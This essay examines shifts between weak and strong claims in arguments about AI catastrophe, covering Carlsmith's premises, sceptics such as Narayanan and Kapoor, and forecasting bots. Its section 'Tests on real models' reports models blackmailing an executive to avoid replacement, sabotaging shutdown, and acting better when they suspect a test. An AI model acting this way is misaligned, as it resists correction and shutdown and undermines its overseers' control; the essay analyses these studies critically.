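*p* × (1 − *h*) > *s*.

The numbers below are invented.

| The AI's goals | *s* | *h* | It tries if its chance of success is above |
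|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 0.001 | 0 | 0.1% |
| A single well-run paperclip factory, which it has | 0.95 | 0 | 95% |
| As many paperclips as possible, with some concern for people | 0.001 | 0.9 | 1% |
| As many paperclips as possible, with more concern for people | 0.001 | 1.2 | It never tries |

The AI in the third row cares enough about people to cancel nine tenths of what it would gain from a takeover. It would still attempt one at a 2 per cent chance of success, because people currently let it make so few of the paperclips it wants. So an AI with only partly bad goals could go as far as catastrophic pursuit. But taking over would be useful to all four AIs, and the second and fourth rows show that catastrophic pursuit doesn't follow from usefulness alone. The calculation also assumes that the AI weighs everything it values in this way, when it might simply refuse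 to do certain things.

The disagreement is largely about how far the goals of real AIs will be from the ones we intend. Thorstad points out that an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but wouldn't try to seize power. He thinks the known examples of goals going wrong are far too mild to show that AIs will pursue their goals to the point of catastrophe, and many involve very simple systems. One AI trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys and hoarded them. Language models understand instructions much better. Thorstad told GPT-4o, which was not the best model at the time, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

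The refusal shows that the model understood what people would want, but not that it cared. A system that wanted power would have a reason to give the same answer, and Thorstad acknowledges that such a system would be unlikely to reveal its plans. To learn whether models care, we have to look at what they do when they can act.

Advocates can also fall back on the weaker conclusion that nobody can be confident beforehand that training has removed an AI's tendency to seek power over humanity. They then don't have to show that the AI will probably seek it. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI "would be more than enough to worry about". This is a good argument for precautions if the AI would also be capable of taking over. It doesn't support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Tarsney doesn't make that claim and is unsure how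 hard alignment will be.

### Tests on real models

Since 2025, researchers have staged situations in which a model could protect itself by doing something its operators wouldn't want. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, a model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left the models without a good harmless way to achieve their goals.

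In another version, Claude had to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it concluded it was a test. This gap is worrying if it arises because the model behaves better when it thinks people are watching. But Claude's conclusions weren't assigned at random, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways too.

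Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested models in a more mundane situation. The models worked through simple maths problems and received a warning that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told the models explicitly that the shutdown took priority over the maths problems, and the resistance disappeared. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from the models trying to finish the task under conflicting instructions, though the 7 runs remain troubling because o3 had been told to allow the shutdown.

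In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticize this kind of research by comparing it to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were eager to find human abilities, relied heavily on striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to produce sentences in sign language until recordings showed that he was often copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think studies of "scheming" AI risk the same mistakes when they describe a model's behaviour in terms of what it wants, use contrived scenarios or leave out control conditions.

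The criticism applies only partly to these tests. A rate of 96 per cent is more than an anecdote, and Anthropic ran controls in which models that faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals rarely or never used blackmail. But the rates vary too much with the wording to measure a fixed drive for self-preservation. They show what particular models did in particular situations. Such behaviour can still be dangerous, because operators won't always give clear instructions and some real situations will resemble the staged ones.

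These results bear on Thorstad's second claim, about pursuit. They show that some trained models have acted to avoid shutdown or replacement, sometimes by harmful means, which a theorem about optimal agents could not show. They add little to the case for usefulness, since it was already clear that a model has to stay on to finish its maths problems. Blackmailing an executive is also far less harmful than disempowering humanity. To support the claim of catastrophic pursuit, one would need evidence that models go further as the opportunities and stakes grow, and do so across many different situations. The models in these tests are also much less advanced than today's, which may be safer because developers have trained them against such behaviour, or may only be better at recognizing a test.

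## Applying the same test to sceptical arguments

Sceptics also make claims that have a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is usually a sensible remark about how technology spreads, how a chatbot produces text or how little attention people have to spare. The strong reading is a reason to stop worrying about catastrophe. Sceptics can shift between the two as easily as advocates can, and the same tests will show whether they have.

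### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is one of the most influential sceptical accounts of AI's future. They write that its central statement, "AI is normal technology", is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how we should treat it. Someone could accept the description but reject the prediction if they think AI is a normal technology today and expect that to change by 2035. A normal technology can still have large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

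In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call their thesis "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. They argue that a long causal chain connects better AI to effects on society. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so there are many points where we can step in, and we needn't worry so much about how fast AI improves. On this view, we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

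The same guide contains much stronger claims. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", and that controlling AI without first giving it the right values "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They use claims like these to argue against drastic policies. They think policies designed for uncontrollable superintelligence will make things much worse if AI is normal.

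Narayanan and Kapoor's defence is that the economic and safety arguments are largely separate. On the economy, they argue that better AI won't by itself remove the obstacles to using it, such as regulation, people's habits and the need to reorganize firms. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. On safety, they point to methods from other fields, such as monitoring, limits on access, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. Someone can accept the economic arguments without the safety ones, but both belong to one worldview, and Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a worldview often seems almost tautological to the people who hold it.

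These sceptical arguments meet the first three of the four conditions for a shift, because they include weak and strong claims together and their conclusions need the strong ones. They don't meet the fourth, because they include separate reasons for the strong claims instead of falling back on the weak ones.

But Narayanan and Kapoor make it easy for readers to shift between readings. They write that anyone who shares their causal understanding subscribes to "the normal technology thesis". A hospital manager who has spent five years installing a records system will probably share that understanding without having agreed that superintelligence is impossible, which they list among the "basic premises" behind both sets of arguments. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, predicts that the phrase "normal technology" will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". A forum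 post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, argues that "normal" is "just the wrong word" if the view allows for a gradual path to systems that can replace people in much of human endeavour.

The word "deploy" in the core thesis also has two readings. It might cover any use of an AI, including a company's use of its own unreleased model. The claim that harm comes only from deployed AI is then weak and almost tautological, because an AI that nobody runs can't do anything. Deployment could also begin on the day training ends, which leaves little time to step in. Alternatively, "deploy" might mean adoption by ordinary businesses and households. The thesis is then much more reassuring, because adoption usually takes years, but it is no longer obvious that harm can't happen sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention the possibility that an AI agent "escapes" from an inconspicuous operator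 and copies itself.

### Scott Alexander's response

Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself to superintelligence within a few years. His reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, addresses the strong claims. He argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, not the most cautious, and he thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so the usual obstacles hardly slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their conclusion about slow adoption doesn't cover one of Alexander's three groups.

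The two sides also disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now, partly because "using AI" is ambiguous. Alexander cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent used it to help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. They also note that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Alexander answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, and gives the example of Amazon, where the average person spends only a few minutes a week.

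When discussing superintelligence, Alexander borrows a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and others, which "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size is hard to define. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

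The joke works against the argument that superintelligence is incoherent. Even if "intelligence" is too vague to measure, an AI could still be far better than us at everything that matters for taking control. The joke works less well against the argument that superintelligence is impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about *power*, the ability to change one's environment, and they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they deny that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people using AI, and they think we can stop capable systems from gaining too much power. These are claims about the world, so a point about definitions can't establish or refute them.

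Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander had mostly talked past them. He had argued, for example, that there was no reason why evolution on the African savannah would have made humans the best possible forecasters. But they had never claimed that biology fixes human ability. Modern people forecast better than their ancestors because they have better data, training and tools. They chose not to answer him point by point and preferred moderated conversations, and they were also working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team.

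### Testing the prediction about forecasting

The disagreement about forecasting is useful because we can check it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason is that some tasks have a high *irreducible error*, which no forecaster can avoid because the events are partly random. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin with better than 50 per cent accuracy, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best human forecasters are already close to the limit for geopolitical events.

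Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared AI forecasting programs ("bots") with professional forecasters since 2024. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the ten professionals had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten best bots and compared them with the professionals' combined forecasts. If an event happened, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question was

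100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each season. The last column below converts that average into how much less probability the bots typically gave to what happened.

| Season | Bots' average score | Probability given to the actual outcome, compared with the professionals |
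|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% less |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% less |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% less |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% less |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% less |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals each still beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

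Another test gives a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about unusual events. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolated from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with how humans performed in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation.

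The prediction has survived so far, because bots have matched the best humans but not outperformed them. Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he had found no "decisive refutation" of it. He expects the answer to be clear by mid-2028. The scores so far are consistent with bots either levelling off near the best humans or continuing to improve. Levelling off would support the idea of a limit near human performance, but if they keep improving, we should expect AI to pass the human level in other skills too.

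The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he thinks they are close. (He works with a company that makes one of the bots.) He considers speed their main advantage, because they can do a week of his research in half an hour. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that human slowness doesn't matter for most tasks outside games like chess. But Alexander got a forecast about the common cold in five minutes for $8, when a team of superforecasters might have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. So AI could change how people use forecasts even if it never becomes more accurate than the best humans.

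The prediction could itself shift between a strong and a weak reading. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that human ability depends on our mastery of tools, "including AI", and that better AI may improve both sides of the comparison. Suppose that in 2028 a bot easily beats teams of experts who use only spreadsheets, but not teams who use the bot. In the terms of the original essay, the prediction would have failed. Someone could still defend it by counting the bot among the humans' tools. But then it would be almost impossible to refute, since the experts could copy the bot's answer, and its being correct wouldn't show whether the bot needed them. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't defended the prediction this way, and the guide still refers to "relatively simple computational tools".

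A failed prediction would weaken some of Narayanan and Kapoor's views more than others. It wouldn't show that businesses will adopt AI quickly. But they argue that control is "much more tractable" if AI isn't meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, so a bot that clearly outperformed such people at forecasting would weaken their case on safety. Forecasting also doesn't test persuasion, which matters more for control. They point out that participants in persuasion experiments often have to give up very little, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity.

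### "It only predicts the next word"

Other sceptics argue from how language models work. In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that these models write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word is likely to come next. Kelsey Piper writes in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) that Harper has kept promoting the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will transform employment in the short term.

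Piper calls this "highbrow misinformation", a term she takes from the philosopher Joseph Heath for statements that are rarely strictly false but always misleading. She explains that developers do begin by training a model to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text, which produces a *base model*. She installed an old one, GPT-2, and asked it who was president in 1880. It continued her text with invented history, as though the question came from a textbook. Developers now train the base model further to follow instructions, and use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to give answers that are accurate and that users like. Piper concludes that Harper's description is false of systems such as ChatGPT.

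A reader objected in the comments that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage of its training, and that the later stages only shift its predictions. The reader is right in one sense, because a trained chat model still calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. But the later stages adjust those probabilities to produce good answers, so they no longer estimate what a human author would have written next.

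"Likely" therefore has two meanings here. It could mean likely to appear next in ordinary human text, which describes a base model, or it could mean that the trained model itself gives the token a high probability. The second meaning makes the claim true of nearly everything a chat model writes, but trivial. Piper points out that chatbots can write deliberately surprising sentences when she asks for them. Such sentences are unlikely in ordinary text, but the model gives them a high probability after her request.

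The trivial sense places no limit on what a model can write. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it. For example, if a model gives "Rutherford" a probability of 0.9 as the first word of its answer and then gives "Hayes" 0.95, the probability of the two-word answer is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Any set of probabilities for whole texts can be broken down in this way, including one that strongly favours correct proofs. The word-by-word format doesn't show how much work goes into choosing each word. To predict reliably what follows "347 × 892 =", a system has to get the multiplication right.

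Producing text one token at a time does limit a model, which can do only so much calculation for each token and can't take a token back. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten soon after the release of GPT-4, one commenter called the inability to edit a fundamental handicap, but expected later systems to overcome it by reviewing and revising their work, as they now do. When Piper had Claude modify a video game and the game crashed, she mentioned that there was a screenshot on her desktop. Claude found it, read the error message and fixed its mistake, still writing one token at a time.

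Mathematics provides even clearer evidence. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported in November that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its library, then certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lean checks every step, so text that merely resembled a proof would fail. The certified proof shows that a system that writes token by token can contribute to mathematics that nobody had managed before, though it doesn't show what Claude could have done without a human collaborator.

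Harper could reply that none of this is *understanding*. Piper quotes the claim that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. This claim is strong and openly stated, and it may even be true if understanding requires consciousness. But someone can lose their job to a system that doesn't understand what it is doing, and a system that feels nothing might still resist being switched off. To reach a conclusion about jobs or danger, Harper needs a claim about what the systems can do. Piper asks why anyone whose real argument is about consciousness would retreat to "mumbling about token prediction".

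Sceptics have better evidence than this. Another of Piper's readers pointed out that Claude struggled to operate ordinary graphical software and that Anthropic was still advertising more than 100 engineering jobs. The failed attempts to invent a new training method, described earlier, are evidence of another limit. People found these limits by watching what AI does, and they will find out the same way when the limits disappear. Refuting Harper's argument shows only that this one argument fails. The same reader complained that some people treat the failure of the "parrot" argument as proof that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, which is a shift in the other direction. Piper avoids that shift, because she thinks there are reasons to expect large effects on jobs and reasons to expect small ones.

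### Existential risk as a distraction

Some critics say little about whether AI could destroy humanity. They object that talking about it draws attention away from the harm that AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation, invading privacy and treating people unfairly. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from a *Nature* editorial, a blog post by Thorstad and remarks by critics including Timnit Gebru. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

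- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the debate about policy and argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

A further premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask of each claimed effect whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would be a distraction. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives are prominent in many industries' debates about regulation, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. Politicians have also acted on current problems. California's governor signed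 several bills on issues such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

They also doubt the final premise, because concern about one risk can increase concern about others. They cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while attention to existential risk rose, and that organizations working on it were still getting funding. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. (One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk.)

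Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because it compares attention to present harms before and after the talk of extinction, while the argument is about how much attention they would have received without it. Suppose a newspaper published 100 articles about present harms in 2022 and 150 in 2024. If it would have published 200 in 2024 without the talk of extinction, that talk displaced 50 articles even though the total went up. If it would have published 120, the talk led to 30 more.

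An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who hears talk of catastrophe. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

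This is good evidence against one version of the argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. But a minister with one free slot for a bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose between concerns in a way that an ordinary reader doesn't. The experiments don't cover such decisions, or the effects of years of news coverage.

The weak claim, that attention and money are limited, is plainly true. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias and abuse out of training data might help with present harms but do nothing about existential risk. The strong claim is that talk of existential risk has displaced work on present harms. To support it, a critic would have to identify lost work, such as a bill that a legislator dropped or a programme that a funder closed, and show that the talk was the reason. A critic could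 examine the UK's 2023 summit on AI safety, which emphasized existential risk and had limited room on its agenda. Swoboda and colleagues reply that climate summits likewise concentrate on global warming rather than air pollution. That may justify the agenda, but it doesn't show that nothing was left out.

A critic is shifting if they keep saying that doom-mongers have derailed work on present harms, but reply that "attention is limited" whenever someone asks for cases where this happened. It isn't shifting to say that limited attention is a reason to watch for such displacement.

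Even proof that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms wouldn't settle whether people should talk about it less. A fire alarm draws attention away from a meeting, but we call it a distraction only if there is no fire. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, calls the idea that AI will destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and complains that it takes the focus off more important things. If she is right about the probability, her complaint is much stronger, but it then depends mostly on that claim about probability. This can be easy to miss when people call existential risk a "distraction", because they are already assuming that present harms deserve the attention more.

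### From "unproven" to "safe"

Each of these arguments, if it succeeds, removes a reason for expecting catastrophe, but it doesn't show that catastrophe won't happen. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten used the phrase "null hypothesis football" for the dispute in which one side assumes that the risk is zero until somebody proves otherwise, the other assumes that AI is dangerous until somebody proves it safe, and each tries to leave the burden of proof with its opponent.

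A sceptic in that discussion saw no evidence that AI could have a form of intelligence as far beyond ours as ours is beyond animals', and so didn't worry about it. When asked whether there was evidence that such intelligence was impossible, the sceptic answered that there was also no evidence against alien warships being on their way to demolish the Earth. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a danger deserves attention merely because nobody has ruled it out. But it doesn't show that the two dangers are equally unlikely, since companies are spending enormous sums to build more capable AI and nobody has seen any sign of alien warships.

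How much a lack of evidence of danger should reassure us depends on how likely we would have been to find some if the danger were real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and the model passes a safety test that safe models always pass. If the test catches six out of ten dangerous models, the chance falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.90), or about 4 per cent. If it catches only one in ten, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. The second figure may be closer for a model that can recognize tests. Someone who finds a flaw in an argument for doom hasn't tested a model, and should lower their estimate to whatever their other reasons support, which might be a little lower or much lower.

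The new estimate may still change which policy is justified. On the invented figures used earlier, the long halt was worthwhile only if catastrophe was more than 10 per cent likely, and the slowdown only if it was more than 2 per cent likely. A sceptic who persuades a minister to lower an estimate from 20 to 3 per cent has defeated the case for the halt but not for the slowdown. To defeat the case for the slowdown as well, the sceptic would need positive reasons to think catastrophe very unlikely, or reasons to think the slowdown would cost more or achieve less.

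Narayanan and Kapoor do offer positive reasons in their arguments about control. They also recommend preparing for catastrophic risks by making society more resilient, and they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong. A reader who cites them to show that AI is safe therefore leaves out the control arguments, which would have to succeed, and the precautions they recommend in case those arguments fail.

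## Mapping an argument so that each claim has one meaning

An *argument map* is a diagram that shows a whole case on one page, which makes it harder to quote half of the case and leave out the rest. Each claim appears once, in its own box, and arrows show which claims support or attack others.

An argument map meant to expose shifts in meaning needs stricter rules than an ordinary diagram, because "AI is dangerous" is as vague in a box as it is in a sentence.

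### How to draw the map

1. Write each claim as a full sentence that someone could deny. "Takeoff speed" is only a topic, but "AI will go from human level to far beyond it within a year" is a claim.
2. If a sentence has two readings, give each reading its own box.
3. Draw an arrow between two boxes only if the first claim, exactly as written, is a reason to believe the second.
4. Join premises that work only in combination, and keep independent reasons apart.
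5. Add any premise that the speaker left unstated, and give it a dashed border.
6. Attach each objection to the thing it attacks. This is a box if the objection denies a claim, and an arrow if it accepts the claim but denies that the next one follows.

Steps 4 and 5 are conventions that Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, describe from a university course.

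According to one of the ten arguments for existential risk that AI Impacts has collected, AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will probably hand most decisions over to them. People would then lose control of the future, and the future would probably be bad for them. The word "decisions" has a weak and a strong reading here, so the claim that AI will make most decisions needs two boxes in the map, one for each reading.

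| Box | Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions. | Evidence about AI's progress |
| Decisions (weak) | AI systems will make most of the choices involved in carrying out people's wishes. | Ability |
| Decisions (strong) | AI systems will choose most of society's aims, and people won't be able to overrule them. | Nothing yet |
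| Control | People will lose control of the future. | Decisions (strong) |
| Outcome | The future will probably be bad for people. | Control |

The shift appears as a gap in the map. The evidence supports only the weak reading, but the conclusion depends on the strong reading, which has no support on the map. If both readings had shared a single box, "AI systems will make most decisions", the evidence would have appeared to support the conclusion.

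An advocate can try to close the gap by arguing that people who rely on AI to carry out their wishes will gradually let it choose their aims too, and will then be unable to take that power back. This may well be true, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

The map also shows which part of the argument each objection disputes. AI Impacts includes the counterargument that people don't generally lose power by owning software that far outperforms them, even if it makes many "decisions" on their behalf. Someone can make this objection while accepting the claim in the weak box, because it disputes only the step from there to the strong one. Someone who predicts that most organizations will refuse to let AI make their choices is disputing the weak claim itself. Evidence that companies already delegate work to AI would answer the second objection but not the first.

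Splitting a box can also help an advocate by showing which of several reasons matters. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, discusses three reasons for expecting advanced AI to be "goal-directed":

- Goal-directed systems are useful, so companies will want them.
- Training may produce them by accident.
- A system with somewhat inconsistent preferences has a reason to make itself more consistent.

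The argument then assumes that a goal-directed AI would try to control everything it could. That is plausible for a *utility maximizer*, which always does whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences. But a company may only want a system that usually gets a job done. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if–then rules. It would tidy reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to tidy.

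On a map, commercial demand supports the weak claim, "AI systems will usually achieve the goals that users give them". It may count against the strong claim, because a maximizer could take a small mistake in its instructions to extremes, and buyers would want to avoid that. The point about consistency supports the strong claim. Grace thinks this point is broadly right but isn't sure that real systems would fix their inconsistencies. Someone who wants to rescue the argument would therefore do better to work on the point about consistency than on commercial demand.

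### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is easy to map because he numbers the premises and states how likely he finds each one, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research or persuasion. The systems must also make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people.

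| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
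| 5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the total to 5 per cent. He later raised it to more than 10 per cent in a note that gives no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell from it which ones he had become more worried about.

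The fourth premise is much clearer in this full version than in his summary, which uses the phrase "high-impact ways." By his figures, $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He stresses that damage on this scale is still very far from the loss of all human power.

Now suppose that someone adopts a stronger reading of the fourth premise, on which AI systems must also seize control of a country. This is less likely, so they might halve its probability to 32.5 per cent. But if AI has already seized a country, humanity is much closer to losing all its power, so the fifth premise becomes more likely, say 80 per cent. (Both of these figures are invented.)

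| Reading of the fourth premise | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak throughout | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Strong throughout | 32.5% | 80% | 5.1% |
| Weak for premise 4, strong for premise 5 | 65% | 80% | 10.3% |
| Strong for premise 4, weak for premise 5 | 32.5% | 40% | 2.6% |

The two consistent readings give the same total because humanity can't lose all its power without some country falling to AI along the way, so both calculations end with the same set of futures. Changing the reading halfway through doubles or halves the calculated risk. An advocate might double it by mistake and a sceptic might halve it, each with a plausible number for every premise. On a map with separate boxes for the two readings, the 65 per cent belongs to the weak box and the 80 per cent to an arrow that starts at the strong one.

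A stronger reading of the final premise does change the total, because it changes the conclusion. If "existential catastrophe" means that everyone dies, and someone thinks half of such losses of power would lead to that, the total falls to 2.7 per cent. A campaigner who cites Carlsmith's 5 per cent as the probability of human extinction is using the total for the weaker reading as if it applied to the stronger one.

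### Whether long chains understate the risk

A long chain of premises can make almost anything seem unlikely. Ten steps at 90 per cent each multiply to only 35 per cent. Yudkowsky has criticized this way of estimating as the "multiple stage fallacy". The multiplication is correct if the conditional probabilities are right, so the objection has to be about how people choose the numbers or what they leave out.

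Carlsmith discusses three such problems. One is that people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. For example, someone thinking about today's world might give the fifth premise a probability of 10 per cent instead of 40, which would reduce the overall probability to 1.3 per cent. But the fifth premise is about a world in which AI has already done $1 trillion of damage. That world has probably ignored or mishandled smaller warnings, so it may be worse than ours at preventing a disaster.

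People may also be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, in which case every extra premise lowers the total. The conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For instance, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for routes the premises don't cover.

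He replies that using fewer premises is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to happen. Someone who estimates the probability of catastrophe directly may forget that people could notice the problem and correct it. He also repeated the calculation with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. Rewording the premises to describe things going well also made little difference.

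These checks are weaker than they look because, as he acknowledges, he had already spent a long time thinking in terms of the six premises. A better check would ask one group of people for the six probabilities and a separate group for the overall probability. If the answers differed a lot, that would show that one of the methods was misleading.

The decimals in the tables make the arithmetic easier to follow, but they are much more precise than the estimates behind them. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. On the invented costs used earlier, a 1 per cent risk justifies neither the slowdown nor the long halt, while a 40 per cent risk justifies both. So the map is more useful for finding which premise two people disagree about than for estimating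 the risk.

### Maps of the wider debate

Several people have tried to map whole sets of arguments. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, which includes a diagram of disputed hypotheses. The diagram has separate boxes for a sudden jump to human-level AI and a sudden jump from there to something far more capable. They found that published work had often blurred the two.

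But the diagram breaks some of the rules above. In some parts, Cottier and Shah use "alignment" to mean that an AI does what people want, and in others only that it tries to. An AI can try and fail, so evidence for one reading may not support the other. Cottier and Shah also leave out premises that they consider important but apparently uncontroversial, including the orthogonality thesis. People in the field mostly accept that thesis, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

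Some of these omissions are deliberate. A reader who asked about one of the arrows was told that a weaker connection would not fit within the diagram's "clutter budget". The person who replied was also somewhat unsure, after a few months, why the existing arrow was there. A sentence on each arrow would have helped, though it would also have added to the clutter.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a larger successor to this diagram. The successor covers the routes to advanced AI, how suddenly its abilities might grow, whether safety research would help, and how things might go wrong. It usefully separates takeover by one system or coalition from a gradual loss of control. Users can attach probabilities to the boxes and see how a change in one affects the others.

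*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on automating this kind of mapping, estimates that formalizing a single argument by hand took 200 to 400 hours of expert time. Updating a map meant rebuilding most of it, and users needed specialist software. The people whose arguments were mapped often couldn't check the result themselves.

AI Impacts' list of ten arguments is much easier to read. Each argument has a few numbered premises and some counterarguments. One counterargument is that claiming AI will have "large impacts" means little, because electricity also has large impacts and nobody thinks power companies threaten humanity's existence.

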